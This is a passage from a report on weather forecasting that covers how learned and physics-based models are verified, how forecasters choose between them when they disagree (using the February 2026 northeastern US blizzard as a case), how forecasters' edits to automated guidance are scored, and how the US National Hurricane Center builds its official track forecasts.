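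Researchers who organise verification treat explanation as part of it. *Operational verification of artificial intelligence weather prediction* (Casati and colleagues, 2026) sets out nine themes for evaluating learned models, including explainability, traditional scores, extremes and tropical weather. *WP-MIP* (2026), which describes an international comparison of learned, physics-based and hybrid models, uses the same themes. Bröcker and colleagues also want explanation tools built into the standard tests. Specialists would then have months to study the explanations, and forecasters would receive their conclusions as part of the model's record, for instance that it handles moisture badly in a certain type of storm.

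A forecaster can do falsification, another of the nine themes, alone, by looking for output that could not be a real state of the atmosphere. *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) discusses it as a complement to ordinary scores, on which unrealistic forecasts can do well. *WP-MIP* gives the example of a learned model that predicted negative rainfall. A forecaster who sees negative rainfall on a map can reject it in seconds without knowing what caused it.

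For narrow tasks, developers can also avoid the problem by building a model simple enough to read, though no comparably readable model of the whole atmosphere exists. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) uses an explainable boosting machine for overshooting tops, the domes of cloud that push above the top of a severe thunderstorm. This type of model adds up a separate learned curve for each input, so a forecaster can see exactly what each input contributed. Higgs and colleagues describe a Japanese scheme that predicts the rapid strengthening of typhoons by counting how many of 12 conditions are favourable.

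For the forecaster with the 70 percent hail forecast, the question is whether an explanation helps to separate the model's good forecasts from its bad ones. A weather service could test this on old cases. It might take 200 occasions when the product gave about a 60 percent chance of hail and hail followed on 120. Forecasters who did not know the outcomes would sort the explanations into 100 that looked sensible and 100 that looked odd. If hail had followed in 60 cases in each group, the explanations would have added no useful information to the record. If it had followed in 75 of the sensible cases and 45 of the odd ones, forecasters would have good reason to raise the 60 percent when an explanation looked sensible and lower it when one looked odd. Other forecasters would need to sort the same cases using only the weather maps and radar, to check whether they could do it just as well without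 the explanations.

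## Choosing between learned and physics-based forecasts that disagree

A model's good record helps forecasters judge how far to trust it on average, but not what to do when another good model disagrees. On the morning of Thursday 19 February 2026, the GFS predicted a major snowstorm for southern New England the following Monday, with a foot of snow as far inland as central Massachusetts. ECMWF's physics-based model and the UK's predicted that the storm would miss the region completely. The learned models from ECMWF and NOAA were in between, predicting moderate snow around Cape Cod. Bob Thompson, a retired National Weather Service meteorologist, described these forecasts in Blue Hill Observatory's *Significant Weather Blog* (2026) and thought it was probably best not to make a forecast.

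When learned and physics-based models disagree, a weather service still has to issue a forecast. Its forecasters can follow the model with the best record, average the models, weight them differently depending on the situation, choose the one that best fits the latest observations, or give a wider range of outcomes.

### What speaks for each choice

Following the model with the best record is quick and stops forecasters from picking whichever model they like that day. But a record that fits the question can be hard to find. Climate Impact Company's *AIFS ENS and ECM ENS Remain Top North America Medium-range Forecast Models* (2026) ranked ECMWF's learned ensemble first for North American temperatures six to ten days ahead, over 30 days that included the February storm. A forecaster can infer little from that ranking about where the edge of the heavy snow will fall.

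Averaging the forecasts protects against the worst errors, and hurricane forecasters have long relied on it. It works less well when the models predict different events. If one model predicts 12 inches of snow and another predicts none, the average is 6 inches, which neither model predicts and which may be the least likely of the three amounts.

Forecasters who weight models by situation can use each for what it does well. One Hong Kong forecaster, for example, took tropical cyclone tracks from AIFS and intensity from a physics-based model. But to set the weights, a service needs enough past cases of each situation. It may have hundreds of winter days on record but only a handful of coastal snowstorms in which the learned and physics-based models disagreed.

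When the models already differ in their first few hours, recent observations are the best guide to which one to trust. When they disagree about a storm four days away, forecasters first have to find the feature that causes the disagreement, which may be a trough over an ocean with few instruments. Even a model that fits today's observations can go wrong later.

Stating a wider range is the most honest choice when forecasters have no good reason to prefer one model. It also lets people with different stakes make different decisions. But a forecast of 0 to 24 inches of snow is little help to a school superintendent, and the forecaster still has to say how likely the high end is. If two out of five models predict a major storm, its chance is not necessarily 40 percent, because the models may not be equally good or independent.

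### How much averaging can gain

Suppose two models predict the position of a hurricane's centre, and neither has a consistent bias. Their typical errors (strictly, root-mean-square errors) are σ₁ = 80 and σ₂ = 100 nautical miles. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go the same way in proportion. The best weight for the first model is

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

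and the second model gets the rest, 1 − w₁. The typical error of the combined forecast is

σ = √[ σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) ]

With a correlation of 0.3, w₁ is 7,600 / 11,600, or about 0.66, so the second model's weight is about 0.34. The combined error is about 71 nautical miles, 9 less than the better model's. The table gives the results for other correlations, with a plain average for comparison.

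| Error correlation | Best weight for the better model | Error with the best weights (nautical miles) | Error with equal weights (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 62 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 71 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 76 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 80 | 85 |

At 0.8, the second model does not improve the forecast, because the numbers are the same as if it made all of the first model's errors plus some of its own. Giving it any weight would only add that extra error.

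Independent errors therefore matter as much as accuracy. Suppose a service combines its model, which has a typical error of 80 miles, with an equally accurate one whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.8. The best combination would have a typical error of about 76 miles. If the second model instead had a typical error of 120 miles but a correlation of only 0.3, the best combination would have an error of about 75 miles.

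Nobody knows the correlation exactly. If a service measured 0.3 from 30 independent forecasts, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. A plain average is often a sensible choice, because equal weights add only about 2 miles of error compared with the optimal weights when the correlation is 0.3. The average becomes worse than the better model alone once the correlation passes about 0.58.

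### Do learned and physics-based models err independently?

Learned and physics-based forecasts are likely to share some errors. Shi (2026), of NOAA, notes that the developers of AIGFS trained GraphCast further on analyses from NOAA's own data assimilation system. Where observations are sparse, an analysis relies more on the short physics-based forecast that goes into it, and so takes on more of that forecast's errors. A learned model can pick up these errors during training. Both models may also start from the same analysis and so share any errors in it.

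The two kinds of model make different kinds of error once the forecast is running, as Hogsett and Shi both note. For example, a learned model doesn't use the physics-based model's formula for convection, so it won't make quite the same errors when that formula fails. But the two models' errors can still be correlated. One might make a coastal storm too weak and the other too strong, while both put it 100 miles too far east. For a snow forecast in New York, the shared error in position could matter most.

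A service can use its archive to measure how strongly the two models' errors are correlated. For each past storm, it would record how far east or west of the true position each model put the low, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of errors. It should do this separately for each lead time and variable, since the models' errors might be fairly independent for a storm's track but not for its rainfall. It should also check the forecasts against observations where it can. If it checks both against the same analysis, a flaw in that analysis can count as an error in both and make the models' errors look more correlated than they are.

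The formula also suggests that AI-DOP, ECMWF's experimental system that works without an analysis, could improve a consensus even if it turned out to be less accurate than AIFS. AI-DOP still depends on many of the same observations as the other models, but it avoids one source of shared error.

### The blizzard of February 2026

Forecasters saw the possibility of the storm early. On Monday 16 February, the Weather Prediction Center, which issues the National Weather Service's national rain and snow forecasts, mentioned a possible coastal low for the following Sunday and Monday. On Tuesday it highlighted a threat of heavy snow along the Mid-Atlantic and Northeast coast, according to the University of Maryland's *Blizzard Slames Northeast, Smashes Records* (2026). Weatherboy's *Forecast Models Suggest Significant Snowstorm for New Jersey & Southeastern New England* (2026), published the same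 day, included a GFS map of such a storm.

On the Tuesday before the blizzard of 2026, ECMWF's machine-learned model, AIFS, predicted significant snow for New York City, while its physics-based model predicted no storm (Sutherland, *How AI Beat the Old Guard*, 2026). The Eyewall's *Recapping the mammoth Blizzard of 2026* (2026) shows that AIFS dropped the storm from its forecast that night and did not fully restore it until Friday, although the runs in between moved in the right direction. On Wednesday, Thompson wrote in Blue Hill Observatory's blog that ECMWF's physics-based model had moved from a complete miss to some snow in southern New England, just as the other models were shifting the storm further out to sea.

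By Thursday, the GFS was the only main model predicting a major storm for most of southern New England. The ensembles were more divided. Most of ECMWF's members took the storm out to sea, but several predicted a severe one, and more of the GFS ensemble's members showed at least a moderate effect on the region. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Weather Service office in Sterling, Virginia, called it a "high energy but low predictability pattern".

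Early on Friday, the television station News 12 was still forecasting 3 to 6 inches of snow, according to Calamia (2026), *What you need to know about the snowstorm heading toward the tri-state*. The National Blend of Models, a statistically corrected combination of many models, predicted 6 to 12 inches for the coast, according to Climate Impact Company's *SUN/MON Northeast Coastal Storm Could Produce Blizzard Conditions*. ECMWF's model predicted slightly less than the blend, and the GFS predicted much more. Only the NAM, a regional physics-based model, predicted little or no snow for most of the area. News 12 described it as the model that had been reliable for the station that winter.

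The other models then moved towards the GFS. Thompson reported in Blue Hill Observatory's blog that by three that afternoon they had shifted the storm's track sharply west in 24 hours. He thought the likely cause was a strong trough moving south from Alaska, which weather balloons over North America had begun to sample properly. The Weather Service's New York office issued its first alerts that day.

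At 4.21 on Saturday morning, the office issued blizzard warnings for New York City, Long Island and the Connecticut coast, and forecast 14 to 18 inches along the coast (discussion copied in Rjay, 2026, *The Allsnow Blizzard of 2026*). Its forecasters explained that the models now largely agreed but were still shifting slightly east and west, so they had blended the Weather Prediction Center's forecast with the National Blend. The average of the US, Canadian and ECMWF ensembles was only about a foot at the coast, partly because ECMWF's members placed the storm further east. The National Blend gave a one in ten chance of more than about two to three feet.

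Central Park received 19.1 inches (49 centimetres) of snow, according to preliminary totals in the Weather Prediction Center's *Storm Summary Number 4 for Late February Nor'easter* (2026). LaGuardia Airport had 15.1 inches, Central Islip on Long Island had 31.0, and the airport near Providence, Rhode Island, had 37.9, a preliminary state record. The table compares the New York forecasts with the Central Park total. Its first row is an outlook that Hoodline (2026) reported before the alerts.

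| Forecast or observation | Area | Snow (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Weather Service outlook before the alerts | Most of New York City | 1–3, with a 30–40% chance of 6 or more |
| News 12, early Friday | New York area | 3–6 |
| National Blend, early Friday | Northeast coast | 6–12 |
| Weather Service, early Saturday | Coast of the New York office's area | 14–18 |
| Observed | Central Park | 19.1 |

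### Was the caution a mistake?

Forecasters had reason to doubt the GFS. Tony Gigi, a retired Weather Service meteorologist, went through its snow forecasts for Philadelphia in the winter of 2024–25. For each event, he took the highest total predicted by any run he checked from the previous eight days. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Those computer model snow forecasts for Philly were off* (2025) reports that these totals added up to 129.8 inches, while 8.1 inches fell all season. The same method gave 64.8 inches for ECMWF's physics-based model.

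Gigi's method exaggerates the problem because it uses each model's snowiest run, so a model whose forecasts jump around scores worse. In February 2026 the GFS predicted the storm in run after run. A fairer comparison would use past cases in which it did that for several days while most other models disagreed. Even so, its consistency was weaker evidence than it looked. Successive runs come from the same model, and each analysis builds on the previous short forecast, so five runs that agree are far from five independent forecasts.

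The New York office also had to consider the harm a false alarm could do. David Stark, one of its forecasters, told Bloomberg that staff had waited because the storm's path was uncertain and they did not want to cause needless alarm (republished in Carrier Management, 2026). In February 2024, Boston had received less than an inch of snow after a forecast of up to a foot (Axios, *Northeast snowstorm uncovers forecasting weak spots*, 2024). On Thursday, the office also had reason to wait because better observations of the trough were about to arrive. Waiting a day would leave less time for preparation but could settle much of the disagreement.

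Holding back the warnings was reasonable given what forecasters knew on Thursday, and the blizzard doesn't prove otherwise. If storms followed 30 percent of the time when the GFS was the only model predicting one, a forecaster who always followed it in such cases would be wrong more than twice as often as right, but would still have been right about this blizzard.

The outlook of 1 to 3 inches is harder to defend as a headline. Forecasters also gave a 30 to 40 percent chance of at least 6 inches, but many people would have remembered only the smaller figure. At a 35 percent chance, a precaution is worthwhile on average if it saves about three times its cost when the storm comes. A city might reasonably call in extra plough crews but leave the schools open. To make that choice, it needs to know the chance of both a glancing storm and a severe one.

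The late change left governors and mayors only about two days to convey how serious the storm had become. CNN (2026) reports that people in the Northeast first heard that the storm would probably miss them, and that people tend to cling to the first forecast even after it changes. Officials still imposed travel bans in time, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights in advance, though CNN thought the preparations had also depended on a lot of luck.

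### Why one storm cannot rank the models

Bloomberg reported in its headline that AI had lost to traditional models, but Sutherland concluded from the same storm that AI had prevailed. Both conclusions were defensible because Bloomberg compared the learned models with the GFS, while Sutherland compared AIFS with ECMWF's physics-based model on Tuesday. AIFS would have seemed much less impressive if Sutherland had looked at its run from Tuesday night, which no longer showed the heavy snow.

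The Eyewall called the storm a general victory for the GFS. In its run from Friday morning, the GFS had somewhat too much precipitation overall but correctly put more of it over Delaware, Long Island and south-east New England. ECMWF's physics-based model was much too dry, even on Sunday, six hours ahead. The learned models did about as well as their physics-based counterparts, and AIFS did somewhat better than ECMWF's physics-based model. On Friday, models from the same centre had similar results, whereas on Thursday the two learned models had resembled each other more than either resembled its counterpart. One storm is not enough to show which pattern is typical.

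The GFS also overstated the threat in parts of the Mid-Atlantic, according to Carrier Management. After the weekend, a forecaster in Washington might have thought less of the model than a colleague in New York did. Anyone who followed the NAM on Friday because it had performed well that winter would have missed the storm, although its Saturday forecasts were reasonable.

It takes many storms to rank two models reliably. If one model gives the closer forecast in 60 percent of storms, a service would need about 200 independent storms to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that advantage at the usual 5 percent significance level. Even at ten storms a winter, that would take 20 years, and the developers would have replaced both models long before then. Measuring the size of each error, instead of just counting how often each model was closer, provides more information per storm, and a service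 can enlarge its sample with similar storms from other regions. Learned and physics-based models disagreed again by the Tuesday after the blizzard, when the GFS and ECMWF's physics-based model had both shown signs of another significant storm the following week and a learned ECMWF model gave it a lower chance.

### Recording how forecasters choose

The Weather Prediction Center publishes its reasons for preferring some models to others. Its *Extended Forecast Discussion* (2025) for 3 April describes a disagreement about a trough approaching the West Coast, which the GFS moved faster than the ECMWF and Canadian models did. The forecasters favoured the slower forecast, which also kept them close to the one they had already issued. For the first half of the period they used equal parts of four physics-based models, from the US, ECMWF, Canada and the UK. For the second half they added the averages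 of two ensembles to smooth out the growing differences. They also noted that a minority of forecasts showed significant snow in parts of New England, and put the chance of it below 30 percent.

Most of this is sensible practice, but siding with the majority has a weakness. As the averaging formula shows, two models that agree count as two separate pieces of evidence only if their errors are independent. Staying close to the previous forecast spares the public a series of reversals, and the latest change in the models' output is sometimes only noise. But in February 2026, a New York forecaster who put continuity first would have kept predicting a small snowfall for too long.

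A service could turn such discussions into evidence by keeping a short record whenever the main models disagree. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster would enter each model's prediction, their own choice and the reason for it, and the probability they gave each outcome. Software would add the plain average of the models' predictions. After several winters, the service could compare the forecasters' choices with that average to see when their judgment had helped.

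## Measuring whether forecasters' changes improve the guidance

When a forecaster raises the forecast for tomorrow's maximum temperature from the 31°C in the guidance to 34°C, the weather service can check the next evening which figure was closer. Value added is how much more accurate the official forecast is than the guidance available when it was made, usually averaged over many cases. It is negative if forecasters' changes make the forecast less accurate.

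Calling improved accuracy "value" can mislead, because a more accurate forecast does not help someone who would have made the same decision anyway. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) therefore say that forecasters add "quality", and keep "value" for the benefit to people who use the forecast.

### Making a fair comparison

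The usual formula is

value added (percent) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

where the baseline is the guidance and the forecast is the official one. For scores on which higher is better, the subtraction runs the other way.

The forecasters' errors and the guidance's errors have to come from the same places and times. If one forecast system has no data for a case, the verification software at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology drops that case for every system, according to *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024). Without that rule, a computer failure on a stormy day could leave one of the guidance's worst errors out of the comparison.

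The two forecasts must also predict the same thing. For years, the Bureau's automated forecasts gave the middle of the range of likely winds at a given moment, while its forecasters predicted something closer to the strongest sustained wind in the hour, which suited warnings better. One of the two would have looked biased whichever wind the Bureau had checked them against. The Bureau eventually defined two separate wind forecasts.

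Newer guidance is usually better, so a fair test would compare the forecasters' figures with the last National Blend they could open before issuing them. Before the February 2026 blizzard, the New York office's Saturday forecast was much closer to the final snowfall than Friday's Blend, but the improvement can't be credited to the forecasters because the models had shifted in between.

Whether forecasters' changes appear to improve the guidance can depend on the baseline. A forecaster can easily beat a raw model with a known warm bias, but a simple statistical correction might have done as well. The fairest baseline is the best automated forecast that the weather service could have issued instead.

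An invented example shows why the average alone is not enough. It covers 100 days of temperature forecasts, including 10 days of high-impact weather such as dangerous heat.

| Days | Number | Guidance error (degrees) | Forecaster's error (degrees) | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 3.0 | 3.1 | −3.3% |
| High-impact | 10 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 18.8% |
| All | 100 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 1.7% |

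The forecaster's edits are very useful on 10 days and slightly harmful on the other 90. If the forecaster left the guidance alone on those 90 ordinary days, the overall gain would rise to 4.3 percent, with much less work. A manager who saw only the bottom row would miss this and might conclude that editing is hardly worth the effort.

But ten days are too few to be sure of the larger gain. If the daily difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 1.5-degree improvement runs from about −0.6 to 3.6 degrees. Forty independent days would narrow it to roughly 0.5 to 2.5 degrees, but the days of a single heatwave are not independent.

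The service must also avoid selecting high-impact days by how hot they turned out. Otherwise, a forecaster who added three degrees to the guidance every day of the summer would appear skilful on the unexpectedly hot days, while the false alarms on other days would go unscored. The Bureau uses a threshold-weighted score, which keeps every day but counts only errors that matter at extreme values. With a threshold of 40°C, a forecast of 30°C on a day that reaches 33°C is not penalised. A forecast of 42°C on a day that reaches 35°C is penalised, and so is a forecast of 37°C on a day that reaches 42°C. Loveday and Hertneky (2025) use threshold weighting in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* to compare a learned model with a physics-based one on extreme rain.

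### The American records for rain and temperature

The longest records come from the Weather Prediction Center. For rain, Novak and colleagues used the threat score, which divides the correct forecasts of an event by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. Suppose forecasters mark 100 grid squares for an inch of rain. If an inch falls in 50 of those squares and in 50 unmarked ones, the score is 50 / 150, or 0.33.

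Over the two decades to 2012, forecasters' scores for predicting an inch of rain in the first day were 20 to 40 percent better than those of two US physics-based models, the GFS and the NAM. The GFS's score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, but the forecasters stayed ahead. At its long-term rate of improvement, the GFS would have needed about 13 more years to catch up. An earlier study had put the gap at 14 years in 2001. Forecasters' scores also rose and fell with the models' from year to year, with correlations of about 0.9, so most of the forecasters' improvement probably came from better guidance.

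The forecasters' lead over ECMWF's physics-based model was smaller, at 5 to 15 percent between 2008 and 2012. It nearly doubled over those years, perhaps because they were learning when to depart from a model they had only recently begun to use.

The forecasters had no clear lead over the toughest baseline, an automated product that averaged several models, adjusted the result for typical errors and was ready about an hour before their deadline. In 2012, its scores for an inch of rain were statistically indistinguishable from theirs, both one and three days ahead. The forecasters did no better against it on falls of three inches or more, where people are supposed to have the advantage.

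The temperature results follow the same pattern. The usual baseline was model output statistics, a long-established statistical correction. Between 2007 and 2012, the forecasters' preliminary maximum temperatures for three to seven days ahead were 7 to 9 percent more accurate than the statistical guidance available eight hours earlier. They were also 4 to 5 percent more accurate than guidance issued four hours after them, so newer data cannot explain the whole gain. But in 2012 the average of ECMWF's ensemble, once corrected for bias, was more accurate than the forecasters at five to seven days ahead.

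Novak and colleagues, who all worked at the Center, concluded that nobody should claim forecasters were superior until they beat the best guidance. They also warned that their tests against that guidance covered only two years and two weather elements.

Local forecasters did no better against averaged guidance. In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, Baars, Mass and Albright compared official forecasts for 30 US cities with a plain average of four sets of statistical guidance, from July to early November 2003. The table shows their scores and the value added, which is calculated from those scores. Temperature errors are in degrees Fahrenheit, and the rain score is the Brier score, where lower is better.

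| Forecast | Forecasters | Averaged guidance | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures | 2.35 | 2.29 | −2.6% |
| First maximum | 2.04 | 2.10 | +2.9% |
| First minimum | 2.26 | 2.10 | −7.6% |
| Second maximum | 2.51 | 2.52 | +0.4% |
| Second minimum | 2.60 | 2.43 | −7.0% |
| Temperatures that changed by 10°F or more from the previous day | 3.64 | 3.48 | −4.6% |
| Chance of rain | 0.094 | 0.090 | −4.4% |

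The best single set of guidance had a temperature error of 2.56°F. The same forecasters improved on it by 8 percent but did slightly worse than the averaged guidance.

The study should have favoured the forecasters, since each city had a forecast office and they knew the local weather. But it covered only four months, mostly in the warm season, and the researchers did not remove every case with a missing forecast. Mass and Baars (2005), in *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts*, extended the comparison to guidance weighted by its past performance.

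The results of the two American studies seem to conflict on unusual days. In 2012 the Center's forecasters reduced the error by around 15 percent when they changed the statistical guidance's temperature by at least 8°F, but by only about 5 percent when they made small changes. In the 2003 study, people's forecasts were less accurate than the averaged guidance on days of large temperature change.

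The two studies looked at different kinds of days. Novak and colleagues chose cases in which forecasters had decided to change the guidance, while Baars and colleagues chose days on which the temperature changed sharply, whether or not anyone had edited the forecast. The studies also used different baselines. The Center's forecasters could evidently tell when one model's statistical guidance was badly wrong, but an average of several models might have been less wrong to begin with.

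The official measure of heavy-rain forecasts has been a poor guide to where forecasters are needed. The Center's score for forecasting an inch of rain is reported to Congress as a performance measure, but Sukovich, Ralph and colleagues (2014) found in *Extreme Quantitative Precipitation Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* that it does not adequately assess forecasts of extreme events. In *An Evaluation of Extreme Precipitation Forecasts at the Weather Prediction Center*, Stovern, Mahoney and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts from 2012 to 2024 using much rarer amounts for each region, such as the heaviest 1 percent of wet days. The forecasts were best on the West Coast, where they often had some skill three days ahead, and worst inland in summer, where they rarely had any beyond the first day. These scores measure accuracy, not how much forecasters improved on the guidance.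 Inland summer storms may offer forecasters the most room for improvement, or they may be unpredictable for everyone.

### Edits that helped and edits that harmed

Australia's records are more useful for deciding which edits to make, because the Bureau of Meteorology keeps both the automated and the forecaster-edited versions of its public forecast.

During the 2016 dry season in the Northern Territory, forecasters kept making the automated temperature forecasts worse by adjusting them. They didn't know this because they had no access to the scores. Once they saw the results, they mostly left the temperatures alone, and in later seasons the short-range forecasts gained more than a day of skill. A one-day gain means that a forecast three days ahead is as good as one two days ahead used to be.

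Forecasters elsewhere in Australia also came to rely on the automated temperatures, but still changed them in extreme heat because they believed they could improve them. Their changes helped in the summer of 2019–20, when bushfires burned across much of the country. The official and automated maximum temperatures scored about the same on ordinary squared error. But on the threshold-weighted score, which covered temperatures in the hottest 3 percent for each station, forecasters added about a day of skill at short lead times. The improvement was statistically significant for the first three days.

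Wind forecasts improved most where forecasters knew of a particular fault:

- On high mountain peaks, forecasters made large improvements to the automated winds in the summer of 2017–18.
- In south-western Australia, some weather stations measured wind at non-standard heights, and the automated forecasts had learned from an analysis contaminated by their readings. Forecasters corrected the resulting low bias in the winter of 2023 and gained one to two days of skill at short lead times.

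Physics-based models have taken about a decade to gain one day of forecast skill, so the second correction was a large improvement. It required only knowing that something was wrong with the data and applying the same correction every time, without special insight into each day's weather.

Software can apply such a correction too. After the mountain results, the Bureau's scientists interviewed the forecasters, added their methods to the automated system and tested it on past cases. The revised system was more accurate than the official forecasts at lead times of five to seven days, where the forecasters had applied their own methods less systematically. So when forecasters repeatedly improve on the guidance in the same situation, it may be better to correct the guidance and let them look for other faults.

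Loveday and colleagues helped build the verification system and chose examples that show its usefulness. They do not count all the helpful and harmful edits, so readers cannot tell from the paper how often Australian forecasters' changes improve the guidance. They also used the Bureau's own automated forecast as the baseline, which may not have been the best available.

The Australian and American results support leaving guidance for routine temperatures unchanged, especially several days ahead. They support intervening when forecasters can name a reason for the guidance to be wrong, such as a badly placed instrument or a mountain that the model's grid smooths away. The evidence on lead time is mixed. Forecasters' gains over raw models for three inches of rain were largest on the first day, but for one inch they were about as large on the third day as on the first. The evidence on rare events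 is also mixed. Forecasters clearly improved on the guidance for Australian heat but tied with it for American heavy rain.

### The baseline in 2026

All these records predate the use of global learned models in daily forecasting. US forecasters now have to improve on guidance from the National Blend of Models. Huntemann, Plumb and Ruth (2017) compared official US forecasts from July to October 2016 with an early version of the Blend that was ready three hours before them. The two already had comparable skill for temperature and wind at 1,319 weather stations.

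The Blend's temperatures scored better than the official ones only when the researchers checked both against a gridded analysis. The Blend's developers had tuned it to that same analysis, so the test favoured the Blend. Australian forecasters told the Bureau that they would trust scores based on station readings more than those based on an analysis.

Since then the official forecast and the Blend have largely merged. In Manikin and Rudack (2026), *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)*, the Blend's developers explain that the Weather Service now uses it, with only minor edits, as its gridded forecast for days four to seven across the contiguous United States. For the first few days, local offices start from the Blend but still make their own changes.

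The average over the whole map is a very poor measure of forecasters' skill when they edit only a small part of it. If they edit 2 percent of the map and improve those places by 20 percent, the average improves by only about 0.4 percent, assuming errors were similar everywhere to begin with. A service would learn more by scoring the edited places separately and reporting how many there were. To do this, it would need to save the unedited Blend each time and record the hour of every change.

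The baseline has also changed. NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026) dates the upgrade to 5 May. Version 5.0 includes the learned models AIFS and AIGFS, so a forecaster who prefers AIFS's temperature to the Blend's is giving extra weight to a model the Blend already contains.

The Blend also contains human work. For winds near tropical cyclones, version 5.0 uses data from the National Hurricane Center. In a 33-hour forecast for Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, the previous version's strongest wind was below 40 knots, and Manikin and Rudack describe version 5.0's improvement as impressive. For severe thunderstorms, the Blend repackages the Storm Prediction Center's products. Comparing official forecasts with the Blend in these cases would give the software credit for other forecasters' judgment.

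The Blend's developers describe situations in which it goes wrong, and these are sensible places to check whether forecasters' changes help. The Blend corrects each model using that model's errors over roughly the past two to four months. During the season's first heatwave, the correction still reflects late winter and spring, and it can push already high forecast temperatures even higher. The National Weather Service's *NBM Webinar Notes* (2026) add that a blend, by design, weakens any single model's signal of a major event. A forecaster who sees good reason to believe the one model predicting a flood can restore that signal, though sometimes the flood will not occur.

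A service can use paired forecasts to test whether forecasters succeed in these situations. Ganetis, Bodner and colleagues (2018) describe a suitable design in *The Weather Prediction Center Day 8-10 Forecast Experiment*, in which forecasters make their own blend of the guidance to compare with an automated one for the same days. A trial today could add a version that uses only learned models. Such a comparison already exists for hurricane tracks. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, as of September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had been more accurate than the official forecasts that season.

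### What average error misses

Forecasters have long objected that these scores leave out much of what they do. Stuart and colleagues reported in 2006 that the usual average scores for temperature and rain probably hide what forecasters contribute, and called for scoring difficult and high-impact cases separately. The objection is fair, but consistency, timing and usefulness can all be measured, and forecasters may not do better than the guidance on every one.

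One meaning of consistency is that the forecast should not jump at the border between two offices' areas. UCAR, a US consortium of universities that trains forecasters, warns that such jumps can reduce decision-makers' confidence in the weather service. To measure them, a service could calculate the average temperature difference between neighbouring grid points on either side of a border and compare it with the difference between similar pairs of points elsewhere. Local editing creates these jumps, so a national blend has the advantage on this measure.

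Forecasts should also be consistent across variables, and the Blend has done badly at this. In one case, the version before 5.0 gave a single snowfall figure above the 99th percentile of its own range of outcomes at 777 of 8,309 sites. A service could count such contradictions before and after editing to see how many the forecasters removed. It could also count how often the forecast for a particular day reverses direction across successive issues, but it should read that count alongside the error, because a steady forecast can still be wrong.

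A useful measure of timing is how long before an event the forecast first crossed the level at which people act and then stayed there. Suppose a city sends out its ploughs for six inches of snow. If the official forecast settled above six inches 40 hours ahead and the Blend did so 31 hours ahead, the forecasters gave the city nine extra hours. The service would also have to count false alarms, since anyone can gain time by predicting every storm early. Software can also save time. The automated rain forecasts in the study by Novak and colleagues were ready about one hour before the Center's deadline for the first day's forecast and nearly four hours before the deadline for the third day's.

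Scores for maps also leave out the reasoning that forecasters publish with them. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) measures the value of that reasoning by adding the written discussions to a statistical model of hurricane intensity. This cut the error in 24-hour wind forecasts by 10 percent, from 9.89 to 8.90 knots. The discussions evidently contained information that the model's other inputs lacked, though some of it may have been recent observations rather than the forecasters' judgment.

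How useful a forecast is depends on what its users stand to lose. In a hypothetical example, a council pays €20,000 to grit its roads for a night and loses €100,000 if they freeze without grit. Ten nights out of 100 are icy. The guidance predicts ice on 12 nights and is right on 7 of them. The forecaster predicts ice on 17 nights and is right on 9.

- With the guidance, the council pays for 12 nights of gritting and 3 nights of damage, €540,000 in all.
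- With the forecaster, it pays for 17 nights of gritting and 1 night of damage, €440,000 in all.

The forecaster was wrong on nine nights and the guidance on eight, but following the forecaster saves €100,000. The Bureau's software includes a measure called relative economic value, which expresses what a forecast saves as a share of what a perfect forecast would save. Savings are measured against the cheapest policy without a forecast, which for this council is never to grit. The guidance scores 57.5 percent and the forecaster 70 percent.

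A second council with quieter roads might lose only €40,000 on an icy night without grit. It would pay €360,000 if it followed the guidance and €380,000 if it followed the forecaster, so the edits that helped the first council would cost this one €20,000. A weather service could run the calculation for several kinds of user, but it would still need the councils' gritting records to find out whether they act on the forecast.

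## Setting the official hurricane forecast when a learned model is more accurate

Hurricane tracks are the clearest case of an official forecast being less accurate than some of the guidance used to make it. In 2025, the US National Hurricane Center's first season with learned models, a Google DeepMind model predicted storm positions more accurately than the Center's forecasters at most lead times. It was still more accurate than they were in October 2026. The forecasters could usually consult the model before issuing their own forecast, so they had to decide how closely to follow it.

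### How the Center makes a forecast every six hours

The Center issues a new forecast for each storm every six hours. Each forecast cycle starts at a fixed time, such as 12.00 UTC, and the forecast comes out three hours later. The forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its strongest sustained wind at eight lead times from 12 hours to five days.

Most of the large models finish too late for the official forecast. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the GFS run that starts at 12.00 is not complete until about 16.00, an hour after the forecast has gone out. Software therefore takes the 06.00 run and shifts it to match the storm's observed position and strength at 12.00. If the 06.00 run put the centre 20 nautical miles too far west at 12.00, the software moves the later positions east to compensate. DeepMind's model runs in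 under a minute, but it can't start until an ECMWF analysis is available, so forecasters use an adjusted version of its previous run too.

Forecasters also look at consensus aids, which combine forecasts from several models. For tracks, TVCN takes an unweighted average of whichever member models are available. HCCA, the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program's Corrected Consensus Approach, weights its members by their past performance and tries to remove their biases. If one model has been placing storms too far north in its three-day forecasts, HCCA moves that model's forecast position south before combining it with the others.

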